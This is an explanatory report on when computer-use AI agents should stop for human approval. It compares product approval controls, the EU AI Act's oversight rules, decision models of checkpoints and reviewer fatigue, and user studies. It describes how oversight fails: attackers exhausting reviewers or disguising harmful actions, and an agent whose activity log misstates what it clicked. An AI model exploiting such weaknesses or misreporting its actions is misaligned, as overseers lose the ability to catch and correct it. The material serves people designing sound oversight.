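Action approval screens for risk in two steps. The software's developers mark some kinds of action as always needing approval and others as never needing it. For the rest, an AI model assesses whether the particular action could be harmful or hard to reverse. Clicks fall into this last group because a click can either open a menu or submit a loan application.

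Final verification begins when the agent presents its answer. The user can check the answer against the trace and screenshots, ask follow-up questions, or change the plan and continue, as some participants did in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*. This works well for a search, where a wrong answer only means trying again. But if an applicant finds the diagnosis in a screenshot at this stage, the lender has already received it.

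### The controls compared

| Product | Trigger | Moment | Information shown | Available responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Work, cloud browser | An action that is hard to undo or creates a commitment; missing information | Before the action, possibly while the user is away | The proposed action and its details | Confirm, supply information or stop the task |
| Codex on the desktop | First use of an application; sometimes a sensitive action | Before the application or action | The application Codex wants to use | Allow or refuse, with an "Always allow" option |
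| Claude in Chrome, manual, older panel | Start of the task; departure from the plan; sensitive action | Before work begins, then before such actions | Websites and intended approach | Approve the plan or ask for changes; later allow or decline |
| Claude in Chrome, manual, newer panel | Every action | Before each action | The proposed action | Allow once, allow all for the website or deny |
| Claude in Chrome, automatic | Some blocked actions; sensitive actions | After the block, or before the sensitive action | Not documented in detail | Not documented in detail |
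| Copilot Studio | The model's judgement that it needs confirmation or information | During a pause that lasts until the reviewer answers or the deadline passes | Agent, tool, question, deadline and a link to the run | Typed information, or "Yes" or "No" |
| Magentic-UI | Start and end of the task; risky action; agent's question | Before, during and after the work | Plan, live browser, trace, screenshots and final answer | Edit the plan, approve or reject an action, take over, ask questions |

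Only the newer Claude panel requests approval for every action, and only in manual mode, which is not the default. Developers have become doubtful about such requests. In responses to a United States government consultation on agent security, Anthropic and Perplexity named approval fatigue as a central weakness, and Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to people. Researchers at Google DeepMind expect attackers to exploit reviewers directly, by wearing them out with requests or showing them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

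One proposed answer is graduated autonomy, in which an agent has to ask less often as it builds a record of reliable work. This makes sense for repetitive tasks, but the record has to come from similar cases. Success on fifty loan forms without a health question is little evidence of how the agent will handle the first form that has one.

Product documents cannot show which of these arrangements works best, and public descriptions often omit even the timing of controls. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 46 research papers and 17 other public sources on agents. Of these 63 sources, 37 clearly described how the system records its actions, but only six clearly described where the checkpoints fall. Shi and DiFranzo deliberately chose sources rich in technical detail, so the proportions do not represent the industry, and a developer may have controls it does not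 publish. A reader can more easily make the opposite mistake of assuming that a published control works. Anthropic's guide shows that Claude in Chrome has a "Deny" button, but not whether people press it at the right moment.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers, the companies that develop AI systems or market them under their own name, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the organisation that uses it. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

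- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt

Article 14 doesn't require approval of every action or specify when an agent must ask. Some of its requirements are difficult to meet for computer-use agents. An overseer can't reverse a disclosure, and stopping an agent halfway through a form is safe only if the earlier pages contained nothing harmful. Being aware of automation bias offers modest protection, since even training does not prevent it.

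The requirements do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

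Most consumer agents may remain outside Article 14 even then, because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on what its provider intends it to do. The lender's software is high-risk if it assesses the applicant's creditworthiness. Her own agent probably is not, because it only fills in the form, although it handles the same diagnosis and is the one that might disclose it.

Providers can also rule out sensitive uses in their documentation. Microsoft states that computer use in Copilot Studio is not intended for recommending or scoring people in areas such as hiring, healthcare or finance. An employer that used it to rank job applicants anyway could legally count as the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties of Article 14. The legal position is less clear for a general-purpose agent whose developer neither names nor excludes such uses.

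Singapore's governance framework for AI agents is more specific about when to ask. It calls on organisations to set checkpoints for high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and user-defined limits.

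## Models of when an agent should stop for a check

Singapore's framework lists the kinds of actions that call for a checkpoint, but developers can't tell from such a list how many checks a task needs or where to put them. Researchers have tried to answer these questions with mathematical models that assign a numerical penalty to each interruption and to each mistake that an interruption could prevent. The oldest of these models covers a single question to the user. Newer ones schedule checks over a whole task or account for the reviewer getting tired.

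### Horvitz's rule for a single interruption

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, LookOut used a text classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule an appointment. It could then do nothing, fill in an appointment for her, or ask whether she wanted one.

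LookOut chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. Let p be the probability that the user has a goal G, such as scheduling a meeting. The expected utilities of acting (A) and of not acting (¬A) are:

EU(A) = p · u(A, G) + (1 − p) · u(A, ¬G)

EU(¬A) = p · u(¬A, G) + (1 − p) · u(¬A, ¬G)

Here u(A, ¬G) is the value, on a scale from 0 to 1, of acting when the user did not want it, and the other terms follow the same pattern. Plotted against p, each expression is a straight line. The lines cross at a threshold p*, and setting the two expressions equal gives:

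p* = L / (L + B)

L is the loss from an unwanted action, u(¬A, ¬G) − u(A, ¬G), and B is the benefit of a wanted one, u(A, G) − u(¬A, G). The agent should act only when p, the probability that the action is wanted, is above the threshold p*. If L is nine times B, the agent needs to be more than 90% sure that the action is wanted.

Asking the user adds a third line. Asking is usually worth less than doing the right thing unprompted and more than doing the wrong thing, so it is the best choice for intermediate values of p. This creates two thresholds, one between doing nothing and asking, and one between asking and acting.

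Suppose an agent has found the loan applicant's hospital bill and must decide whether to enter her diagnosis. Let p be the agent's probability that she wants it entered, and assume the following invented utilities. Entering the diagnosis is worth 1 if she wants that and 0 if she doesn't. Leaving the box empty is worth 1 if she wants it empty and 0.5 if she wants it filled in. Asking is worth 0.9 either way, because she gets the right result but has to stop what she is doing. The agent should leave the box empty if p is below 20%, enter the diagnosis if p is above 90%, and ask if p is in between.

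If the user is busy and asking is worth only 0.7, the agent should ask only when it is between 60% and 70% sure that she wants the action. If the value of asking falls below two thirds, it should never ask. Horvitz similarly argued that unwanted actions are worse when the user is concentrating on something else. He also found that people read longer messages for longer before they wanted help with scheduling, so his scheduling assistant, LookOut, waited longer before offering help with those messages.

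The rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. An agent that fails to recognise a problem, as GPT-4.1 usually did on BLIND-ACT, will estimate p as close to 1 and go ahead without asking. A developer could instead train a predictor on records of when users intervened.

Researchers have since adapted the rule to agents built on language models. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weighs the expected gain from a question against the mental effort of answering it. Its method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in four kinds of task, including flight booking and medical diagnosis. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) defines the agent's utility as U = R − λA, where R is the reward for the task, A is the burden on the user's attention, and λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of that burden. A question adds more to A if it is demanding or avoidable.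 Asking the applicant for an income printed on her payslip would therefore add more than an equally easy question about whether to name her relatives.

These frameworks imply that the timing of a question matters, but *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that they do not measure how much.

### A schedule for a whole task

Horvitz's rule treats each decision separately, but an early mistake in a long task can spoil everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for the set of checks that minimises the total time to a correct result.

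They first watched eight people supervise existing agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. After a practice task in which they checked every step, participants checked only when the agent had finished. Most of them went through the same cycle:

1. **Confirm:** The user compares the final screen with what she expected.
2. **Diagnose:** If something is wrong, she goes through the agent's history from the beginning until she finds the first wrong step.
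3. **Correct:** She tells the agent how to fix that step.
4. **Redo:** The agent repeats the work from that step to the end.

All 40 trials included confirmation, 35 went on to diagnosis, and 33 reached correction. Seven of the eight people disliked checking only at the end. The most common error was a mismatch between what the agent reported and what it did. In one case, the activity list read "click July 4th" while the screenshot showed July 9th selected, so a user who read only the list would have missed the error.

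The model makes four assumptions:

- The result is clearly either right or wrong.
- The user doesn't know the task well, so she reviews the steps in order.
- Errors carry forward, so every state after a wrong step is also wrong until someone corrects it.
- Once the user has confirmed a step, all earlier steps count as correct.

The loan form fits some of these assumptions poorly. Whether a diagnosis in an optional box is an error depends on what the applicant wants. Zhou and colleagues saw the same ambiguity when an agent chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links. The last assumption also requires the user to notice every error when she checks, but people missed an existing error in five of the 40 trials.

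Suppose the user has confirmed step i and the next check comes after step j. In slightly condensed notation, the expected time from there to the end of the task is:

T(i, j) = Cⱼ + P(i, j) · V(j) + Σₘ F(i, m) · [D(i, m) + Kₘ + R(m, j) + V(m − 1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i + 1 to j at which the first error might occur. The terms are:

- Cⱼ, the time to confirm the state after step j
- P(i, j), the probability that all steps since the last check are correct, found by multiplying their individual success rates
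- F(i, m), the probability that the first error is at step m
- D(i, m), the time to inspect each step from i + 1 to m
- Kₘ, the time to explain the correction
- R(m, j), the time for the agent to redo steps m to j
- V(j), the expected remaining time from a confirmed step j if all later checks are in the best places

For example, if the agent gets each step right 90% of the time and has taken five steps since the last check, the probability that all five are correct is 59%. The probability that the first error is at the third step is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. In that case the user inspects three steps and the agent redoes three. The equation omits the agent's first pass through the task, which takes the same amount of time under any schedule.

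An algorithm finds the best schedule by working backwards from the last step, which is always followed by a check. For each earlier step, it calculates which next check gives the lowest expected time. If the agent changes its plan after a correction, the algorithm runs again on the remaining steps.

The algorithm places checks further apart when each check takes longer, and closer together when diagnosing errors or redoing work takes longer. In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, it placed a check after nearly every step when the agent's success rate per step was 70% or lower. At 99%, it placed only one check, at the end. When four steps in the middle were less reliable than the rest, it concentrated checks around them.

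### The experiment with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule against a single check at the end. Each of the 48 participants, recruited from a university community, used both arrangements for shopping, image editing and the cooking game Overcooked. This within-subjects design reduces the effect of speed differences between people. The agent was simulated, with a fixed speed and planted errors. The tasks had 8, 12 and 16 steps, with assumed success rates of 87.5%, 91% and 93% per step.

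Participants took an average of 228.86 seconds per task with intermediate checks, compared with 264.70 seconds when they checked only at the end, a reduction of 13.54%. The reduction was 17.44% for shopping, 15.64% for Overcooked and 7.46% for image editing. Each confirmation was 38% shorter with intermediate checks because participants had fewer steps to consider. They spent more time confirming in total, but saved more than that extra time on diagnosing and redoing. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred intermediate checks, seven preferred a single check at the end, and two had no preference.

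Intermediate checks reduced the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. Shayegani and colleagues found that computer-use agents often go wrong early, which suggests that early checks would be useful for them too.

The average saving probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use. Each participant's comparison used six runs that all contained an error. The seventh run had no error, but there was no matching run to compare it with. When a run has no errors, extra checks only add time. At the success rates Zhou and colleagues assumed, about a third of runs would be free of errors, and a better agent would have many more.

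The experiment also did not compare the schedule with other intermediate schedules. Zhou and colleagues did that in simulation by placing checks at random and varying their number. Too few checks led to long repairs, and too many wasted time on confirmation. Their schedule was only slightly faster than the best random one, which had the same number of checks. This suggests that most of the benefit in these tasks came from choosing the right number of checks rather than from their exact placement.

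After the study, 83% of participants agreed that intermediate checks helped prevent harmful errors. This is their opinion of the method rather than a measured effect, because nothing in the experiment could cause lasting harm. The planted errors were a missing replacement for an out-of-stock item, a badly applied image mask and a wrong ingredient in a game.

### A simplified example

The trade-off between checking and redoing can be worked out by hand in a simpler model with invented numbers. A task has 20 steps of 20 seconds each, and a check takes 30 seconds. If a check finds an error, the agent redoes the whole segment since the last check, and the user checks it again. Checks never miss an error. With an error rate of e per step and a check after every n steps, the expected time in seconds is:

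(20 / n) × (20n + 30) / (1 − e)ⁿ

With a check every five steps, each segment takes 130 seconds, including the check. At an error rate of 3% per step, the probability that a segment passes is 0.97⁵, or about 86%, so each segment needs 1.16 attempts on average. The average time is therefore about 151 seconds per segment and 606 seconds for all four.

| Check | Expected time, 3% errors per step | Expected time, 0.5% errors per step |
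|---|---|---|
| After every step | 1,031 s | 1,005 s |
| Every 5 steps | 606 s | 533 s |
| Every 10 steps | 624 s | 484 s |
| Only at the end | 791 s | 475 s |

At a 3% error rate, checking every five steps is the fastest of the four schedules. Below about 0.7%, including at 0.5%, a single check at the end is fastest. If only time matters, more reliable agents therefore need fewer checks. Checking every step is slowest at both 3% and 0.5% because the checks alone take ten minutes.

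### Harm that cannot be redone

This calculation assumes that the only harm from an error is the time it takes to repeat some steps. But if step 8 is the click on "Next" that sends the relatives' phone numbers to the lender, repeating the step doesn't undo the disclosure. At an error rate of 0.5%, the applicant would discover the disclosure only after step 20 under the fastest schedule. Even a check after every step would come too late, because the numbers would already have been sent.

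Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their model counts only time and leaves out harms such as permanently deleted files and privacy breaches. They suggest extending the redo term to include money, emotional harm and risk. This would help when an early error leads to harm several steps later, because a check in between could prevent the harm. It would do little about harm that occurs as soon as the agent takes the wrong step. Zhou and colleagues leave out the time for explaining a correction when they place checks, because every error needs a correction whenever the user finds it. Immediate harm would drop out for the same reason, since it has already happened whenever the user finds the error. They also suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, whatever the agent's estimated accuracy, and these could prevent immediate harm if they come before the action.

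Horvitz's reasoning can show when such a checkpoint is worth the interruption. Let q be the probability that the page contains an unwanted disclosure, c the chance that the applicant notices it, and H the harm, measured as the number of seconds she would give up to avoid it. A 30-second check is worthwhile if q × c × H is greater than 30. With q at 0.5% and c at 70%, H must exceed about 8,570 seconds, or 143 minutes. If she would spend an afternoon to keep her relatives' numbers private, she should check that page, even though the agent makes this mistake only once in 200 times. A misspelled street name that she can correct later would not justify the same check.

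The agent also has to know which actions are irreversible. *Task-State Governance* (2026) divides the actions of screen-operating agents into three classes. Ticking a box on an unsubmitted form is reversible. Sending a mistaken notification is compensatable, because a second message can cancel it. Completing a financial settlement is irreversible.

A website can make an irreversible action look reversible. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state exists, the person or agent can write it back without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change. An "Edit" button on a lender's site may meet the first two conditions but not the third, because the lender may already have seen the original entry.

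*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) builds these distinctions into a rule for choosing among direct execution, automatic verification, a trial run in an isolated copy, and human approval. The rule multiplies the probability that an action is wrong by the seriousness of the consequences. It allows trial runs only for reversible actions and reserves human approval for serious irreversible ones. In simulated tasks of 20 actions, 7.02% of tasks ended with a seriously harmful error under this rule, compared with 14.75% under a gate based only on the probability of error. When automatic verification was the only check available, the rate rose to 15.53%.

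A simpler gate that ranked actions by probability times consequence did slightly better on harm, at 5.82%, but sent 12.6% of actions to a person instead of 8.7%. Both results depend on the simulation's assumption that human approval removes 96% of errors, however many requests the reviewer has already answered.

### A reviewer who gets tired

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls as requests accumulate. A risk gate for a programming agent sends the reviewer every action that scores above a risk threshold. Turan labelled 125 possible actions, such as installing a package or deleting files, as safe, needing approval, or dangerous enough to block, and deliberately included many hard cases. An AI model scored most of the unclear actions for risk.

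Mistakes in the two directions have unequal costs:

| Correct label | Cost if the action runs without asking | Cost if the gate asks |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0 | 1 |
| Needs approval | 5 | 0 |
| Should be blocked | 50 | 1 |

These penalties favour asking. If an action is either safe or should be blocked, asking carries a penalty of 1 in both cases, while not asking carries an expected penalty of 50 times the probability that the action should be blocked. The gate should therefore ask whenever that probability exceeds 2%. With a perfect reviewer, the policy with the lowest penalty asked about almost all of the 125 actions. Turan chose the ratio of 50 to 1, and a smaller ratio would favour fewer requests.

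Turan then gives the reviewer a limited capacity C. After ℓ requests, the probability that she judges an action correctly is:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes in the first 25 requests. Her reliability then falls by two percentage points with each request, to 60% at the 45th and 20% at the 65th, where it stays. A harmful action can now get through if the gate doesn't send it for review or if the tired reviewer approves it. Sending more actions for review reduces the first risk but increases the second.

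| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to ask about | Harmful actions that get through at that share | Harmful actions that get through if the gate asks about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises and then falls as the number of requests increases, in an inverted U. In Turan's model, a reviewer with a capacity of 50 stops more harmful actions if the gate sends 90 of the 125 actions for review than if it sends all of them.

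This curve comes from a model, and no person reviewed the requests. Turan says that the curve follows directly from assuming a reviewer who tires, and that the assumed decline was not fitted to human data. The modelled reviewer also starts out perfect, although automation bias can affect people who are not tired. Even the best settings let through between 22% and 56% of harmful actions, but these rates reflect a weak gate and a difficult set of actions, so they are not estimates of risk in real use.

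The labels are uncertain too. Turan had an AI label the actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly rule-following reviewer. Of the 125 actions, the cautious reviewer labeled 45 safe and the pragmatic reviewer 87. The model's measure of harm therefore depends partly on one person's tolerance for risk.

Psychological research on attention and habituation gives some support to the assumption that people check less closely over time. So does *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which found that 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code approved more of it and commented less as they gained experience, though the code may also have improved. Neither shows how much a reviewer can check before her reliability falls, or how steeply it falls after that. An earlier model, *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), uses a different curve,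 in which performance rises to a peak before it declines, but its human reviewer is also simulated.

Turan's formula does not account for recovery from fatigue. Under it, a reviewer who answers 25 requests in the morning and 25 after lunch is as tired at the end as one who answers 50 in a row. An applicant who fills in one form may never reach her capacity. The formula also leaves out users who stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) describes users who switched off approval prompts because they faced hundreds in a session.

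The order of requests also matters, because in the formula each request makes the reviewer less reliable only for the requests that come after it. If she could review the riskiest actions first, extra low-risk requests at the end would never reduce the number of harmful actions she stopped. An agent filling in a multi-page form can't sort all its requests by risk, because it has to finish page one before it can see page two. It can, however, group the optional answers on each page and list the riskiest first.

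### The inverted U with invented numbers

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions, 10 of them harmful, and a gate ranks all 200 by risk. The 10 actions ranked riskiest include five of the harmful ones, and the top 40 include eight. As the reviewer receives more requests, they catch a smaller share of the harmful actions among them.

| Actions the gate asks about | Harmful actions among them | Share the reviewer catches | Harmful actions stopped |
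|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 90% | 4.5 |
| 40 | 8 | 70% | 5.6 |
| 200 | 10 | 20% | 2 |

If the gate asks about all 200 actions, the reviewer sees every harmful one but stops fewer of them than if it asks about only 10. Asking about 40 works best, although an average of 4.4 harmful actions still take effect.

The result depends on the catch rates, which are invented. If the reviewer caught more than 56% of the harmful actions among 200 requests, asking about everything would stop the most. If she caught less than 56% of the harmful actions among 40 requests, asking about 10 would be better than asking about 40. To know which case applies, a developer has to measure how well real reviewers catch harmful actions at different numbers of requests.

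A better ranking could help more than any change in the number of requests. If the 10 actions ranked riskiest included eight of the harmful ones, a reviewer who caught 90% of those would stop 7.2 on average, with 10 interruptions. The count also gives every harmful action equal weight. A gate that stops five misspelled addresses and misses one disclosure scores better in this table than one that stops only the disclosure, but the applicant would probably prefer the second gate.

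This example and Turan's model both treat exposure (how often the agent attempts something harmful) as fixed and vary only intervention success. They therefore leave out any harm that a rule added during plan review would prevent.

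## An experiment comparing four oversight strategies

In an experiment published in April 2026, Chen, Zhang and colleagues had 48 participants use computer-use agents in a live web environment under four oversight strategies. The agents could behave differently under each strategy, which is necessary for testing whether plan review prevents harm. The researchers measured how often the agents took problematic actions and how often participants intervened successfully, and collected participants' ratings and qualitative evidence about what made them intervene.

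Most earlier studies had tested one interface feature at a time. Zhou and colleagues, for example, varied only when users checked the agent's work. Comparing whole strategies is closer to how people use real products, since one product may combine a plan, several kinds of approval request and a stop button. But if one strategy does better, it is harder to tell which of its parts helped.

### Delegation structure and engagement level

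Chen and colleagues define a strategy by two dimensions. Delegation structure is how the person and the agent divide the task. Engagement level is how far the person gets involved in the agent's work, for example in its overall plan or its individual steps.

The number of times an agent consults its user is a poor guide to either dimension. Suppose the loan applicant answers five requests in each of two arrangements. In the first, she reviews the five steps of a plan and adds a rule that all optional boxes should stay empty. In the second, she approves five clicks as the agent reaches them. Her rule applies to the whole form, while each approval applies to only one click.

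Two strategies can also divide the work in the same way but engage the person differently. The agent might fill in the whole form while the applicant watches every page, or while she cooks dinner and waits for a message. She can notice a problem that the agent has missed only in the first case.

### Fewer problematic actions

Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not equally improve participants' success at stopping or correcting such actions once they became visible.

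The pattern makes sense if a plan helps mainly by setting limits before the agent starts. When the applicant rules out optional answers, the agent has less reason to look for a diagnosis in her folder. If it copies the diagnosis anyway, having worked on the plan doesn't help her notice the filled box on page three.

Small samples could also partly explain a weaker result for intervention. Every task provides evidence about exposure, but only tasks with a problematic action provide evidence about intervention success. In a hypothetical example, researchers observe 50 tasks under each of two strategies, and a problematic action arises in 40 tasks under the first and 25 under the second. The difference in exposure is 30 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 18 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. If people stop about 30% of the actions under both strategies, the margin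 for the difference in intervention success is about 23 points, so an improvement of 15 points could easily go undetected. These calculations treat every task as independent, and the margins would be wider if the same person did several of the tasks.

When a strategy prevents more problematic actions, people have fewer to stop, so there is less evidence about how well they stop them. With 48 participants and four strategies, a weak or inconsistent effect on intervention success is therefore poor evidence that the strategies help people intervene equally well.

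Planting errors, as Zhou and colleagues did, would solve part of this problem, because everyone would face the same mistakes. But a scripted agent makes those mistakes whatever the user puts in the plan, so such an experiment can't show that plan review prevents them. Chen and colleagues could measure prevention because the number of problematic actions could vary, but people using different strategies may therefore have faced different problems.

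### How a lower success rate can accompany less harm

Differences in the problems people face can make a good strategy look bad. Suppose an agent takes 90 problematic actions across a large set of tasks. Of these, 45 are obvious, such as uploading the whole folder of documents, and users stop half of them. The other 45 are subtle, such as leaving a pre-ticked sharing box ticked, and users stop a tenth of them. On average, users stop 27 of the 90 actions (30%), and 63 get through.

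Now suppose plan review prevents 30 of the obvious actions. Of the 60 that remain, 15 are obvious and 45 are subtle. Users who are as alert as before stop 12 of the 60, or 20%. The intervention success rate has fallen by a third, but 48 actions get through instead of 63.

The result depends on which actions the plan review prevents:

| Effect of plan review | Obvious actions left | Subtle actions left | Stopped by users | Intervention success | Get through |
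|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No plan review | 45 | 45 | 27 | 30% | 63 |
| Prevents 30 obvious actions | 15 | 45 | 12 | 20% | 48 |
| Prevents 15 of each kind | 30 | 30 | 18 | 30% | 42 |
| Prevents 30 subtle actions | 45 | 15 | 24 | 40% | 36 |

Exposure falls by the same amount in the last three rows, and users' ability to spot each kind of action is the same in every row, yet measured intervention success ranges from 20% to 40%. Preventing subtle actions avoids more harm because users would have missed most of them. Preventing 30 subtle actions avoids 27 harms, while preventing 30 obvious ones avoids 15, since users would have stopped the other 15.

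Someone who reads a plan quickly will probably catch mostly obvious problems, such as the step "Upload all documents in the folder". A general rule can also prevent subtle ones. If the applicant writes "Don't agree to any data sharing that the loan doesn't require", the agent may untick the data-sharing box without her seeing it.

The table is based on the assumption that users stay equally alert after reviewing a plan, but they might relax because they have already approved what the agent is going to do. If plan review prevented 30 obvious actions but made users half as likely to stop each of the remaining 60, they would stop only six. The other 54 would get through, which is still fewer than the 63 that got through without plan review. In this example, no loss of attention could cancel the benefit, because even if users stopped none of the remaining actions, only 60 would get through.

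If plan review were weaker, a smaller drop in users' alertness would cancel its benefit. Suppose it prevented only 10 obvious actions, leaving 80. Users who were as alert as before would stop 22 and let 58 through. Users who were half as likely to stop each action would stop 11 and let 69 through, which is worse than having no plan review.

A developer therefore can't tell from the overall success rate whether people have become less attentive. One way to find out is to have independent raters, who don't know which actions were stopped, sort the actions into obvious and subtle ones, and then compare success within each group. If users still stop half of the obvious actions and a tenth of the subtle ones, their attention hasn't changed. The developer should also count the actions that get through and weight them by seriousness.

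### Recognising a risky moment

Qualitative evidence from Chen and colleagues suggests why participants who could intervene sometimes didn't. Intervention depended partly on which controls they kept, and partly on whether they could recognise, while the agent was working, that a risky moment required their judgement and wasn't just routine work.

The agent fills in the relatives' phone numbers on the loan form with the same movements it uses for every other box, so the applicant may never press the pause button even if it is always in view, and making the button larger wouldn't help her.

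Chen and colleagues conclude that maximising human involvement is not enough for effective oversight, and that supervision must also bring decision-critical moments to the person's attention in time for her to act. An agent that asks about every click involves the applicant constantly, but it asks to send her relatives' numbers in the same way it asked to open the page.

Visible failures can make people more watchful for a while. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people working with coding agents detected silent defects (errors with no outward sign) more often immediately after a visible failure. The advantage shrank when a correct interaction came in between. Several participants also reported checking later tasks more carefully after experiencing or hearing about a failure.

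This suggests how plan review might reduce alertness. If it prevents crude mistakes, the user sees a run of correct work and loses the cues that would have made her look more closely. She would then be less likely to catch a subtle error than a user whose agent had just made an obvious one. Coding differs from filling in web forms, and nobody has shown that this happened in Chen and colleagues' experiment, but the possibility is a reason to doubt the assumption of equal alertness in the table above.

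The wording of an agent's request can alert the user to a problem before a failure occurs. "Click Next?" looks routine, but the applicant can see what she is deciding if the agent asks, "Send the lender two phone numbers that belong to other people?" Some problems become clear only when the user sees several actions together. An agent may have permission to read the hospital bill and to type into the form, but typing what it read into the form discloses the applicant's diagnosis.

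*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an experiment designed for problems of this second kind. Eighty volunteers each decide whether to approve or deny 12 actions, using one of four interfaces. Two of the interfaces give the same facts about the proposed action, the applicable policy and the agent's earlier steps, but one lists the earlier steps chronologically and the other organises the evidence around the cumulative consequences. Comparing these two separates the effect of arranging information well from the effect of giving people more of it. Comparing a bare approval request with a detailed one could not separate these effects.

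Developers can also decide in advance which moments need to stand out. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* argues that they should explicitly assign a kind of oversight to payments, deletions, password handling, permission changes and messages to outsiders, though not necessarily the same kind for each. For the loan form, a developer might treat typing as routine and any transfer of another person's data as a reason to stop. The applicant would then not have to pick out that moment from dozens of similar ones.

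### Trust in the agent and trust in its plan

No strategy was best on every subjective measure that Chen and colleagues used. The clearest context-dependent differences were in trust, so a developer who chooses a strategy because people trusted it in one setting can't count on people trusting it in another.

More trust isn't always better either. An applicant who trusts an agent that is about to disclose her diagnosis would be safer if she trusted it less. Researchers call trust calibrated when people trust a system that is right and distrust one that is wrong. Measuring calibration requires comparing each person's trust with the quality of what she was judging.

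*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) compared four oversight strategies in an experiment with 248 people recruited online. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early OpenAI model, and worked in a simulation, where it called prepared functions such as "book flight" instead of clicking through websites. It wrote a plan of numbered steps, then turned each main step into exactly one action.

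The experiment had four groups of 60 to 64 people, all working on the same six tasks. One group let the agent plan and act automatically, one could edit only the plan, one could intervene only during execution, and one could do both. People editing the plan could rewrite, add, delete or split steps. Those supervising execution saw each proposed action before it ran and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different action. After seeing the result, they could also ask the agent to try again.

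The first three tasks began with flawed plans and the last three with good ones. The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result.

| Task | Main difficulty | Fully automatic | Execution only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency trades | The plan puts both trades in one step | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card repayment | The plan lacks a step for finding the full card number | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
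| Television repair | The plan has an extra last step that matches no available action | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Weekday alarms | None | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Return flight | None | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip to Japan | The agent tends to choose the wrong itinerary | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency task shows how an error in a plan can become impossible to fix later. The agent turned each main step into one action, so it bought the euros and never sold the dollars. People who joined only during execution could change an action but couldn't add the missing step, and all of them failed. Those who could edit the plan had a button for splitting a step, and a tutorial had explained this one-action rule, but about nine in ten still ended with the wrong result.

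For the trip to Japan, by contrast, the plan was good, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request, and the wrong choice carried over into the hotel booking. Reviewing the plan could not reveal this error because the itineraries did not exist yet. People who supervised execution did significantly better, although more than three quarters of them still ended up with the wrong trip.

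Editing also damaged good plans. In the alarm task, where the original plan was correct, people who could edit it got significantly worse results. Across all six tasks, involving users in planning slightly lowered average plan quality, which the researchers rated from 1 to 5. The full drop may have been a little larger, because the researchers excluded four participants who had each produced more than three low-quality plans.

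*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* reports that in studies of Cocoa, CowPilot and Magentic-UI, which also combine a person and an agent, involving people led to better performance than full autonomy. The results of He and colleagues' experiment are less encouraging. None of the differences between the averages in the table was statistically significant. Involving people helped when they could see and fix a particular flaw, but sometimes hurt performance when there was nothing to fix.

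### People trusted good and flawed plans alike

He and colleagues asked participants whether they trusted that carrying out the plan could give a correct outcome. They counted an answer as calibrated if it was "yes" for a plan with the top rating of 5 or "no" for a plan with a lower rating. The average score was 51% in the fully automatic group and 50% in each of the other three. Since half of the original plans were good, a person who trusted every plan without reading it would also have scored 50%.

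The scores for individual tasks show that participants barely distinguished good plans from flawed ones. In the fully automatic group, they trusted 87% of the good plans and 86% of the flawed ones. The flawed plans were neatly numbered and covered most of what the task required, so they looked as convincing as the good ones. One participant wrote that they had "mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)".

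Lack of effort doesn't explain the result well. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who supervised execution, 114 changed at least one action. Involvement in both stages also increased the workload they reported. Editing plans made people less confident in the planning, but it didn't help them tell good plans from bad ones. People who had used automatic assistants more were slightly worse at judging whether the final result was correct.

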